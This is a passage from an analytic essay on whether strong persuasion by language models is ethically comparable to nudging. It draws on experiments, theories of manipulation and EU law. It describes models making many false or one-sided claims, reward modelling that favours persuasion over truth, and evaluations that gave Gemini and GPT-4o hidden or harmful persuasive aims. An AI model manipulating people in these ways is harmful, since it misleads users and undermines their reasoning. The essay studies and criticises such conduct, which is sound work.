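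Defenders have a similar difficulty. Schmidt and Engelen call effectiveness "a double-edged sword", because a nudge has to work to be worth using, but if it works too well, it raises the worry that people can't easily resist it. Defenders can reply that a cheap letter can be worth sending even if its effect is small. Defenders of a strong default can't appeal to small effects, so they have to show that people know about the default and can easily opt out.

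### What a large effect shows

A good argument may convince nearly everyone and still be easy to reject. Suppose a pharmacist tells a hundred customers that their pills are contaminated, and 99 bring them back. The effect is very large, but each customer could have asked for evidence or kept the pills. Saghai points out that when people call such an argument irresistible, they mean that the reasons are very strong, not that the person giving them exerts irresistible pressure.

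In *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?*, Alan Wertheimer raises a related objection to Saghai's scale of control. He asks whether people could easily resist an influence and yet almost always choose not to. An offer can be too good to refuse without anything being wrong with it. Wertheimer thinks the mechanism of an influence matters for freedom, not how much control it exerts.

On this view, even a weak influence can be objectionable if it works by deception. Universities in Montana told students, accurately, that 81 percent of Montana students had four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. Saghai counts this as a nudge, but would not if the universities had inflated the figure, because students who expect a university to tell the truth are less able to resist believing it. The inflated figure would not count as a nudge even if it changed the behaviour of very few students.

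Disclosure can make an influence both more open and more effective. De Marco and Douglas imagine an employer who tells employees that automatic enrolment is meant to increase their savings. Some employees might think harder about their pension and conclude that the plan suits them. Others might take the default as advice from people who know more about pensions. If fewer employees then opted out, anyone who judged the default by its effect alone would conclude that disclosure had made it more controlling.

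A large effect is more suspicious when it comes with little new information. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) describes a surgeon who could tell a patient either that four out of five people are free of cancer for at least five years after an operation, or that one in five still has cancer. The facts are essentially the same, so if consent were 40 percentage points higher with one wording than the other, the reasons given could hardly explain the difference. But if consent rose by 40 points because patients learned that the operation greatly improved their chances, the reasons might explain all of it.

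Conversations with language models usually contain new information, which makes their large effects less suspicious than similar effects from a change of wording. But some of that information is false, and a long series of claims may leave people little time to check any of them. Whether people can still assess the reasons they are given is a separate question from how far their opinions move.

Saghai's test is also hard to apply when an influence changes what people want. The test is whether they could easily refuse if they didn't want to comply. Wertheimer imagines a man with diabetes who ignores advice to exercise until someone tells him that the disease may cause impotence. He then wants to exercise, and it is unclear whether the test should refer to what he wanted before the conversation or after it. The same problem arises when voters who oppose a policy come to support it after talking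 to a language model.

Saghai acknowledges that the test doesn't apply to someone who has no relevant preference, goal or belief to begin with. People may often be in this position on obscure policies. A large shift in their opinions could then mean that they had few views on the subject, rather than that the persuader overpowered them. In that case the influence wouldn't be a nudge in Saghai's sense, but it wouldn't necessarily be wrong either.

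The argument from effect size therefore doesn't show that persuasion by language models is wrong, though its conclusion may still be true in a narrower sense. Schmidt and Engelen don't count merely giving reasons or information as nudging, partly because it doesn't raise critics' worries about nudges. A conversation that only gives people honest reasons doesn't need the ethics of nudging to justify it, but any other methods it uses need their own justification, however many people it persuades.

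### Where size does matter

The size of an effect matters most when the persuader is wrong. Suppose official advice is bad for one in ten of the people who follow it. A letter with an effect of 1.4 percentage points, sent to 100,000 people, would lead an extra 1,400 to follow the advice and harm 140 of them. Conversations with the same number of people and an effect of 19.7 points would lead an extra 19,700 to follow it and harm 1,970. The conversations would do about 14 times as much harm as the letter, even if both were equally easy to resist.

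Making a nudge easy to resist limits this kind of damage but doesn't prevent it. At the British firm with the 12 percent default contribution, most employees had switched away from the default rate within a year, but a quarter were still at a rate that was probably wrong for them. Officials who are unsure what people want therefore have more reason to be careful with a strong default than with a weak reminder.

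The size of an influence also affects how much power it gives to whoever controls it. Some critics object that nudging gives governments power over citizens that the citizens don't control. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, replies that this objection doesn't apply if nudging is suitably transparent and democratically controlled. Those conditions matter more as influence becomes stronger, because losing control of it would do more harm. Schmidt's reply doesn't cover private companies, since voters can't remove the people who run them. Reach matters too, because a weak influence on millions of people can give its controller more power than a strong influence on a few hundred.

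How much justification a persuader owes depends partly on the choice at stake. Saghai thinks some decisions, such as those about reproduction and the end of life, matter so much to a self-determined life that others should control them as little as possible. Even a nudge may be too much for these decisions, while public authorities may use stronger means for many everyday choices. In *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (2013), Saghai explains that interfering with an important liberty isn't always wrong but requires a heavier justification. A hospital that steered dying patients towards a particular treatment would owe them a very good reason even if it changed only a few decisions, whereas a canteen that got nearly everyone to eat carrots instead of peas would owe them hardly any justification.

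## Does persuading by argument escape the objections to nudging?

Persuasion by argument avoids the objection that nudges bypass people's reasoning, but it can be manipulative in other ways. An argument can rest on false claims or leave out the evidence against it without the listener noticing. In the persuasion experiments, language models made many false claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

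The case for argument starts with critics of nudging, who prefer it. Hausman and Welch contrast nudges with rational persuasion, which offers people reasons and leaves them to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, links this ideal to Kant's view that respecting people means reasoning with them. A canteen that puts fruit first gives customers no argument for eating it, whereas a model that argues for a policy gives people facts they can consider and dispute, and they can ask it for more.

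In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford calls the results of the 2025 experiments "good news for human rationality". The experiments revealed no magic words that change people's minds. According to Stafford, models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and facts were more persuasive than psychological techniques or personal tailoring. Stafford compares models to books, which have always been able to persuade people and contain lies, and says that people should learn to trust models less if they start spreading lies.

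Olson is more worried in *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion*, and compares the models' style to the "Gish gallop", a debating tactic of making points faster than an opponent can answer them. Stafford and Olson both describe models making a large number of claims. Whether such persuasion respects people's reasoning depends on how the claims change minds and whether they are true.

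### Why more claims persuade more people

In the 2026 contest between AI and skilled people, groups of persuaders that made more checkable claims tended to change opinions more. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people to rate their conversation partners. Restricting the AI to human speed and message length mainly made it seem less informative. People rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and they found the restricted AI more human.

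Adjusting for the number of claims reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders to at most 1.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words. Confident language doesn't explain it either, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead.

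Models do more than list facts, though. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models reply to posts on the Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly all the replies contained expressions of trust, such as the phrase in the title. These expressions were much rarer in the human comments that had changed someone's mind. In 83 percent of comparisons, crowdworkers thought the model's reply was more likely to succeed than the human one. But nobody measured whether the replies changed any opinions, so this is weak evidence that friendliness persuades.

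Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations for why more claims persuade more, and their data can't separate them:

- Each claim may add a little to the case, as each witness adds to a prosecution.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person.
- People may take the number of points as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the points themselves.

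People are responding to reasons if they are persuaded by the claims' combined support for the conclusion, or by one claim they find convincing. If the number of claims impresses them instead, the arguments work more like a nudge that triggers a mental shortcut. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, makes the general point that a message can consist entirely of arguments and still persuade for some other reason.

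Relying on quantity can be reasonable. If true positions tend to have more evidence behind them, a long list of evidence is some reason to believe a position. But a language model can produce a long list for almost any position. In the 2025 experiments, models argued for positions from a politically balanced set, so the number of claims they made was little indication of which positions were right. A listener who relies on quantity when a model is arguing will therefore often reach the wrong conclusion.

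Claims seem to matter less as they accumulate. In 2025, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the unrestricted AI's 25 or so extra claims in 2026 would have added about 7.5 points, but the unrestricted AI was only 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one. All three explanations predict something like this, because later reasons may repeat earlier ones, a person who has already heard the decisive argument needs no more, and a list of 37 points may look hardly more impressive than a list of 25. A better test would add true but irrelevant claims to some conversations. If this made them more persuasive, the number of claims would itself contribute to persuasion.

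The contrast between nudges and arguments is also less clear because some nudges give people reasons. The philosopher Neil Levy, whose view McKenna partly accepts, argues that a pension default works as an implicit recommendation. An employee who trusts the employer and stays enrolled is responding to evidence, much like someone who takes a friend's advice. McKenna doubts that this holds for all nudges. The picture of a fly in a urinal improves men's aim without giving them any reason to aim better.

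### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of all the claims above 50, so most of them were broadly accurate.

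But the methods that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy:

| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points, averaged over models | −16 pp for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 pp |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most | +2.3 points | −2.2 pp |
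| Imitating earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 points, could be chance | +4.9 pp |

The second row compares versions of GPT-4o, and the third compares open models. The last row also concerns open models, but it is an exception to the table's general tendency because imitation made models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

The prompt to use facts produced more true claims as well as more false ones. With that prompt, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, 62 percent of them accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, of which 78 percent were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined all the most persuasive methods. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent in the average condition:

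22.5 × 0.30 ≈ 6.8 inaccurate claims

5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9 inaccurate claims

The most persuasive system would give a person more than three times as many accurate claims as usual and more than seven times as many inaccurate ones.

The false claims may be a side effect of producing so many claims, rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it did not become more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims.

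This suggests that a model doesn't need falsehoods to be persuasive. But listeners may not be screening out false claims, which seem to work about as well as true ones. In the 2026 contest, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of all claims accounted for 89 percent. If people had screened out the false claims, the number of accurate ones should have been the better predictor. With only 13 groups of persuaders, this difference could easily be chance. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong associations with persuasion, and with the feeling of having learned a lot.

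They also asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). The question is an imperfect measure of detection, because someone may notice an error and assume it was an honest mistake. But if people had caught many of the errors, the correlation should have been much higher.

People had little chance to catch the false claims. A typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, or about one every 23 seconds, and people also had to read and reply in that time. Believing a plausible false claim in those conditions isn't irrational. People may weigh every claim carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion because some are false.

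The evidence therefore supports Stafford's view that people respond to information, but it counts against the hope that they will soon stop trusting an inaccurate model. In the quiz experiment described earlier, people followed Claude's advice less after it argued against an answer they were confident about. But with unfamiliar policy questions, they may never find out that a model misled them. Stafford wrote before the 2026 results and predicted that trust would fade only in the long term.

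Requiring accuracy does limit what a model can argue for. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to argue accurately made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly affected its ability to debunk them. This fits Stafford's claim that truth has an advantage, but only when the model has to be accurate.

A model's accuracy should also be judged against the alternatives. In the 2026 contest, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A voter who would otherwise have heard a misleading campaign advertisement may be better informed after talking with a mostly accurate model.

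### What makes an influence manipulative

If false or missing information can make an argument manipulative, the definition of manipulation matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several families of theories, none of which is generally accepted.

Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason, as a subliminal message would if it worked the way people imagine. A popular version of this view defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. But nagging and guilt trips also seem manipulative, and people notice them.

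Others see manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason. They disagree about whether the manipulator must know it is faulty. Still others see manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that refusing a drug would cause annoyance. Robert Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure by saying that both work by causing mistakes. In his view, tricked people have a faulty belief or emotion, while pressured people act against their better judgement.

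Language models raise a further problem because many of these theories assume that a manipulator has intentions. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", choosing whichever will produce the desired behaviour. The reward modelling in the 2025 experiments closely fits that description, since it picked the draft reply predicted to shift opinion most and did not reward replies for being true. But it is doubtful whether the system intended anything in the sense that a person does.

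Michael Klenk's account covers this case. He defines manipulation as influencing someone without caring whether the method shows them reasons to think, feel or act as the influencer wants. Someone who builds or runs a persuasive system can therefore manipulate people without intending to deceive anybody. Stafford similarly remarks in a side note that the accuracy results "sound a lot like the formal definition of bullshit", which is saying what sounds good regardless of whether it is true.

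None of these theories specifies exactly when leaving something out is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even an information nudge might manipulate through its choice of facts. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) gives an example in which Anna wants to persuade Bob that abortion should be legal. She knows some facts about foetal development that Bob would see as evidence against her view. She doesn't mention them because she thinks he would be wrong to see them that way.

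Breakey uses the term *rational manipulation* for cases where someone sincerely argues for a view but deliberately withholds true information because the listener might count it against that view. The listener must also have no compelling reason to expect the omission. If Anna does this to Bob, she offers him only sound reasons, but she decides which evidence he gets to weigh. Breakey thinks she wrongs him even if her conclusion is correct. Bob may also abandon his belief when he learns what she left out.

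### Three conversations

An invented example can show how these accounts differ. A city plans to charge drivers who enter the centre, and a campaign for the charge runs a chatbot. The charge would reduce traffic and pay for more buses, but it would be hard on night-shift workers who have no bus home. Maya, who is mildly opposed, might have any of these conversations:

- **Accurate and balanced.** The chatbot makes ten true claims in favour of the charge. It also brings up the night-shift workers and explains why it still supports the plan.
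- **Accurate but one-sided.** The chatbot makes twenty true claims in favour. The campaign has told it to avoid the subject of night-shift workers, and Maya thinks she is talking to a neutral assistant.
- **Fluent with errors.** The chatbot makes thirty claims, nine of which are false, including one about a study that doesn't exist. The campaign told it to use as many facts as possible and never checked them.

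Suppose that Maya moves 12 points towards supporting the charge in each case. The accounts then give these answers to whether the conversation manipulated her:

| Account of manipulation | Accurate and balanced | Accurate but one-sided | Fluent with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, since she can't see the selection | Unclear, since she sees the claims but not the errors |
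| Trickery, if the persuader must know the reasons are bad | No | No, if the campaign believes its case is sound | No |
| Trickery, judged by the result | No | Yes, if her picture of the charge is distorted | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | No |
| Disregard for whether the method shows reasons | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Withheld evidence | No | Yes | Only if it also withholds evidence |

The balanced conversation is acceptable on every account, although it changed Maya's opinion as much as the others did. None of the conversations involves pressure, but that might change if the campaign wanted her to act. In the petition experiments, leading people step by step towards more specific promises produced more signatures than giving them facts about the issue. This may work partly because people feel awkward about going back on what they have said, which is closer to pressure than to argument.

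Whether the one-sided conversation counts as manipulation depends largely on what Maya expects. Breakey doesn't count it as rational manipulation when lawyers, salespeople or politicians leave out the other side's case, because people know what their job is and can look for other sources. If the chatbot had opened by saying that it worked for the campaign, Maya could have looked for other sources too. She is in a worse position because it didn't, and many people use chatbots for neutral information. McKenna adds that a persuader can appear to set out plain facts while choosing them very selectively. A chatbot's even, encyclopaedic tone could easily make a selective account seem like plain facts.

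Breakey also accepts lack of time as an excuse. A persuader with two minutes may have to leave out weaker objections, but the excuse is less convincing in a longer conversation. A model that makes twenty points in favour could also have mentioned the night-shift workers.

Breakey's definition requires the persuader to believe the view being argued, which fits language models badly. The models in the experiments argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, and it is unclear whether a model believes anything in the relevant sense. In the example, the campaign's staff believe in the charge and gave the instruction, so the definition can apply to them. Breakey also says that an argument outside the definition may be wrong for the same reasons. Hiding evidence from someone is hardly more respectful when the persuader doesn't believe the view being argued.

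True claims can also lead people to false conclusions if the facts that refute those conclusions are left out, and checking each claim would not protect a listener from this. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model told to argue accurately still raised belief in conspiracy theories that were mostly false, though it may not have followed the instruction perfectly.

The accounts disagree about who is responsible in the conversation with errors. Nobody at the campaign knew that the claims were false, so there was no manipulation on a theory that requires knowledge. On Klenk's account, it is enough for manipulation that the campaign didn't care whether the claims gave Maya real reasons. The evidence on accuracy makes Klenk's account more plausible here, because if listeners can't tell which claims are false, the campaign can't leave the checking to them.

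Anyone who thinks all these verdicts depend too much on definitions can take the philosopher Anne Barnhill's suggestion to identify the feature of an influence that worries people and ask whether that feature is a problem. Maya could then complain, without a theory of manipulation, that the campaign hid relevant evidence or gave her false information.

Even the balanced conversation could be wrong in some settings. McKenna cites George Tsai's argument that merely presenting relevant evidence can fail to respect someone's autonomy. Tsai thinks that for some choices, it matters that the decision is the person's own as well as correct. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a list of local care homes, and it replies with a fair and accurate case for moving his mother into one. He may not have started thinking about the decision, and he didn't ask for advice. Even if the chatbot's reasons are excellent,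 they could keep him from forming his own.

Other problems appear only across many conversations. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, considers some worries about persuasive AI overblown, but argues that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people use to discuss moral and political questions. Hackenburg and colleagues are also concerned that companies could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If most people in Maya's city got their arguments from the same two or three models, and those models rarely mentioned night-shift workers, the workers' case could drop out of public debate even if no one made a false claim.

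## What conditions should strong persuasion by AI meet?

A strongly persuasive model should at least be accurate and disclose the purpose of its persuasion. The conditions for nudges are a useful start, but each needs changing before it can protect someone in a conversation. Disclosure has to cover the persuader's purpose as well as the use of AI. Being free to leave a chat doesn't undo a change in belief. And it is hard to rely on people's own judgement of whether persuasion benefited them if the conversation changed that judgement.

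### Disclosing the purpose as well as the AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Telling people this doesn't seem to make them harder to persuade. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference.

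Other evidence on labels is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes experiments in which people preferred vaccine messages from health authorities to those labelled as AI-written, and rated identical arguments as less persuasive when told an AI had written them. But people can rate a message poorly and still change their minds after reading it.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested disclosure in live conversations. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, using the fact-heavy instructions from the 2025 British experiments. One group saw no disclosure and another saw a prominent AI label. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Support rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure,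 13.1 with the label alone, and 6.3 with the label and instructions. The label probably made little difference because at least 98 percent of each group, including the one that saw no disclosure, knew they had talked with an AI.

People who had seen the instructions argued back more and thought the campaign behind the chatbot deserved stronger penalties. They didn't end the conversation sooner, but everyone had to stay for two turns, so the experiment can't show how many would have refused to start.

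Halving the effect of persuasion doesn't necessarily make people better informed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't report whether participants discounted false claims more than true ones. If people discount both equally, a truthful campaign loses as much influence as a dishonest one. The order to hide its aim may also have made the chatbot look especially bad. An honest campaign wouldn't give that order, so disclosure might reduce its influence less.

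Some detailed warnings work less well. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The warnings slightly lowered trust in the model but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. A warning may work better when it identifies the conclusion the model is steering people toward, though the two experiments differed in too many ways to confirm this.

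For strong persuasion, publicity should mean telling people before the conversation who is behind the chatbot, what position it will argue for and how it will do so. An operator could lie about all of this, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They suggest as a model the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor but don't cover chatbots.

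### Leaving the chat and undoing the belief

Closing a chat window is easier than opting out of a pension, but it doesn't undo a false belief formed in the chat. An employee who regrets joining a pension plan can fill in a form and stop contributing, but someone persuaded of a false claim thinks it is true and so has no reason to seek a correction. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation corrected the false claims from the first, but only because the researchers knew about them and arranged for the correction.

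An easy exit from persuasion should therefore include a chance to reconsider. A campaign could give people a transcript with sources and wait a day before asking them for money or a signature. The petition experiments instead presented the form as soon as the conversation ended.

The best objection to a waiting period is that it also stops people who have good reasons to act. Many of those who signed petitions already supported the cause and just needed a prompt, and some would forget by the next day. A delay therefore makes more sense before a large donation or an investment than before a signature.

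### Which judgement counts

Suppose a woman prefers to keep her savings in cash, but after twenty minutes with a bank's chatbot she wants to put them in shares. The bank has harmed her according to her earlier judgement but helped her according to her later one. Counting only the earlier judgement would make it wrong to talk people out of mistakes about their own interests, while counting only the later one would permit any deception that changed their minds.

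A better test is whether she would keep her new view after learning how the chatbot had changed it. If she found out that the bank earned a commission and had told the chatbot not to mention fees, she might well change her mind again. Researchers could run this test by showing participants the model's instructions afterwards and asking the same questions again. The test isn't perfect, because some people may reject good advice out of resentment at being steered.

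The benefit condition also doesn't cover most political persuasion. A city that asks drivers to accept a charge for the sake of cleaner air isn't claiming that each driver will gain, so its persuasion needs a different justification, such as the benefit to the public.

### Conditions that strength adds

**Accuracy** is the easiest extra condition to defend. Listeners in the persuasion experiments rarely noticed false claims, so Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the models. The main objection is that someone must decide what is accurate. On a new or contested question, a checker may reject a true claim because the evidence for it is recent. A campaign could reduce this problem by letting its model make uncertain claims if it says they are uncertain.

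**Balance** means raising the strongest considerations on the other side. It matters because a selection of true facts can mislead, but a strict rule requiring balance could make weak objections look strong. For example, a chatbot that discussed every rumour about a vaccine would leave people worse informed. A more reasonable rule would require only the facts that could change a careful person's decision, although campaigners and their opponents will disagree about which facts those are.

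People can also **consent** to persuasion. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, note that many people seek it out, such as by paying for coaching or help with losing weight. Consent has limits, since someone who hires a fitness coach to push them hasn't agreed to be shamed about their body. The stronger objection to requiring consent is that the people who most need to hear an argument may be the least willing to hear it. If campaigns could talk only to people who had opted in, they would mostly reach their own supporters.

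**Limits on repeated exposure** would address the possibility that regular conversations keep renewing an effect that would otherwise fade. Nobody yet knows whether they do, so a strict limit would be premature. It could also cut off someone who came back with a question. To avoid cutting people off, a rule could stop a campaign from starting another conversation on the same subject but let the person start one.

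**Equal access for opposing sides** would prevent a side from winning because it has the better model. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasive AI could help small charities compete with richer rivals. But suppliers could still choose which positions their models argue for. A rule could require suppliers to serve every side, but they would then have to help people argue for things that are false or dangerous. That objection is weaker if the accuracy condition also applies.

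The amount of justification required for persuasion by AI should depend on how much harm it would do if it were mistaken, including whether people could reverse what they did. Requiring more justification for larger expected effects follows from the earlier point that a strong influence does more damage when the persuader is wrong. Taken literally, though, that rule would penalise good arguments, because strong evidence changes more minds than weak evidence does.

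One objection to all these conditions is that they would restrict AI while human campaigners carry on as before. If an honest chatbot lost half its effect because it had to disclose its purpose, while a misleading leaflet stayed as effective as ever, voters could end up knowing less than they would have without the disclosure rule.

This is a good argument against rules that apply only to AI, but not against the conditions. Legislators could require all paid political persuaders to name their sponsors and correct false claims, as the EU's advertising rules already do in part. Stricter rules for AI would still make sense where it differs from people. For example, a campaign can use one set of instructions to run a model in a million private conversations that no journalist or opponent would hear.

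### How researchers test for manipulation

Enforcing any of these conditions requires a way to detect when a model breaks them. Google DeepMind ran one of the largest tests so far, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). In nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting people to support a policy, choose a risky investment or prefer a certain food supplement. They told one version of the model to use manipulative techniques. They gave another version only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking with a model.

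A second model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent of replies from the version given only the goal. Both versions changed opinions on policy more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly from each other. The instruction to manipulate did raise one measure of belief change in the finance experiments and one in the health experiments.

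People changed their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that testers should measure manipulative behaviour separately from its effects. That is sensible, but their list of eight cues does not cover two of the main worries about fact-heavy persuasion. A model could give someone ten invented statistics, or a true but badly incomplete account, without using any of the cues.

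*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday advice instead of open argument. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o questions such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim that could harm the user, such as promoting paid products or encouraging dependence on AI. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that people moved towards the belief the model was promoting.

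Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the transcripts. Nearly all the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of only 0.14. They conclude that safety audits should look for manipulative language and also measure changes in belief.

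Their comparison is too harsh on the detectors, though. It used the size of each change regardless of direction, so a person who moved away from the model's advice counted the same as one who moved toward it. A detector can also be right that a model tried to manipulate someone even if the attempt failed.

### What the law and developers forbid

The EU AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the aim as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. But the ban is narrower than that aim. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, it applies only if all of these are true:

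- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The guide gives the example of a chatbot that promotes self-harm. A campaign chatbot that wins over voters with one-sided facts would probably fall outside the ban, because it would be hard to show that any voter had suffered significant harm. The same is true of many false claims about policy. The law therefore covers manipulation with serious consequences, but most of the conditions above are either left to other rules or not covered by any rule.

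The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not weaken this ban. The changes did not suspend any prohibition already in effect, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, these bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and increased the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten.

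Developers also have their own rules. Akbulut and colleagues report that several now mention manipulation or related ideas in documents they publish about their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Google included manipulation test results in its published description of Gemini 3 Pro. But such tests have no settled standard, and developers' safeguards differ widely, as the 2026 conspiracy experiments showed. Company rules also can't bind someone who downloads an open model and retrains it to persuade.

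### A reminder letter or a vaccination chatbot

Suppose a health agency wants to reach 100,000 people who are overdue for a vaccine. There seems to be no trial that compares a reminder letter with a chatbot for this purpose, so the agency has to rely on rough estimates. A letter with the average effect in the government trials would lead to 1,400 extra vaccinations. If 2 percent of the people invited to use a chatbot did so, and it raised vaccination among them by 10 percentage points, the result would be 200:

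100,000 × 0.014 = 1,400

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 200

The chatbot figures are invented and may be generous. The Google researchers found the weakest effects in health. When given only a goal, the model was less likely than the information cards to strengthen people's existing preferences, possibly because the cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from other people, were unusually convincing.

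The agency could use both by sending the letter with a link to the chatbot, so that people who had forgotten would get a reminder and people with doubts could ask questions. The letter easily meets the nudge conditions, since anyone can throw it away and the agency can defend it in public.

The chatbot needs more care. It should start by naming the agency and saying that it will recommend the vaccine. It should mention the known side effects and how common they are, even if that puts some people off. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that well-reasoned advice can still do harm when someone lacks a crucial fact, as when a parent serves a nutritious meal to a child with an unknown allergy. The chatbot should therefore ask about allergies and refer difficult cases to a nurse.

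Suppose that these disclosures halved the chatbot's effect, as they did in the British experiment, and that its effect simply adds to the letter's. The total would fall from 1,600 extra vaccinations to 1,500. The loss could be smaller, because few people would be surprised that a health agency favours vaccination. A public agency also can't count on keeping its instructions secret, and if people learned that it had hidden them, they might trust its next letter less. That risk is a reason to disclose even for someone who thinks 100 vaccinations are too many to give up for openness.

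### A campaign to halt dangerous AI development

Suppose a campaign believes that companies may soon build an AI system that could kill a very large number of people. It wants the government to halt this work, and it uses a persuasive model to win public support. The model could help by explaining technical arguments to people who would never read a report about them.

To meet the conditions, the model would have to name the campaign and the policy it supports. It would have to explain why some experts dispute forecasts of catastrophe. It would also have to raise the main objections to a halt, namely that it might delay medical research and achieve little if other countries continued.

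Equal access is a particular problem here because the campaign may need to rent its model from the companies it wants to stop. Those companies could stop their models from producing arguments for a halt while allowing arguments against one. The campaign could use an open model instead, but its opponents might have access to more capable ones.

The campaign also needs support that lasts. A halt might have to survive several elections, but most of the shift in the British experiments faded within ten months. If the campaign showed legislators polls taken straight after the conversations, it would mislead them about what voters were likely to think a year later.

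The argument for breaking the conditions when the stakes are this high starts from a common view, which El-Sayed and colleagues describe, that manipulation is wrong in itself but other moral considerations can outweigh the wrong. Most people would lie to get a neighbour out of a burning house. If a campaign had strong evidence of a coming catastrophe, and deceiving voters would help to prevent it, refusing to deceive them would protect their reasoning but put their lives at risk.

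The case against an exception is that the campaign is relying on a forecast, whereas the person at the burning house can see the fire. An honest debate is one of the few ways the campaign could discover that its forecast is wrong. Its opponents could also claim the exception, since they may sincerely believe that a halt would cause millions of deaths by delaying cures. If both sides deceived people, the outcome would depend on which had the more persuasive model, and voters would have little chance of finding out which danger was real.

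An exception would also gain the campaign less than it might seem, because open persuasion still works. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, revealing the chatbot's instructions cost it 6.3 points of its effect. If that advantage faded at the same rate as the average shift in the British experiments, which fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 0.9 points would remain after ten months:

6.3 × (1.9 / 12.9) ≈ 0.9

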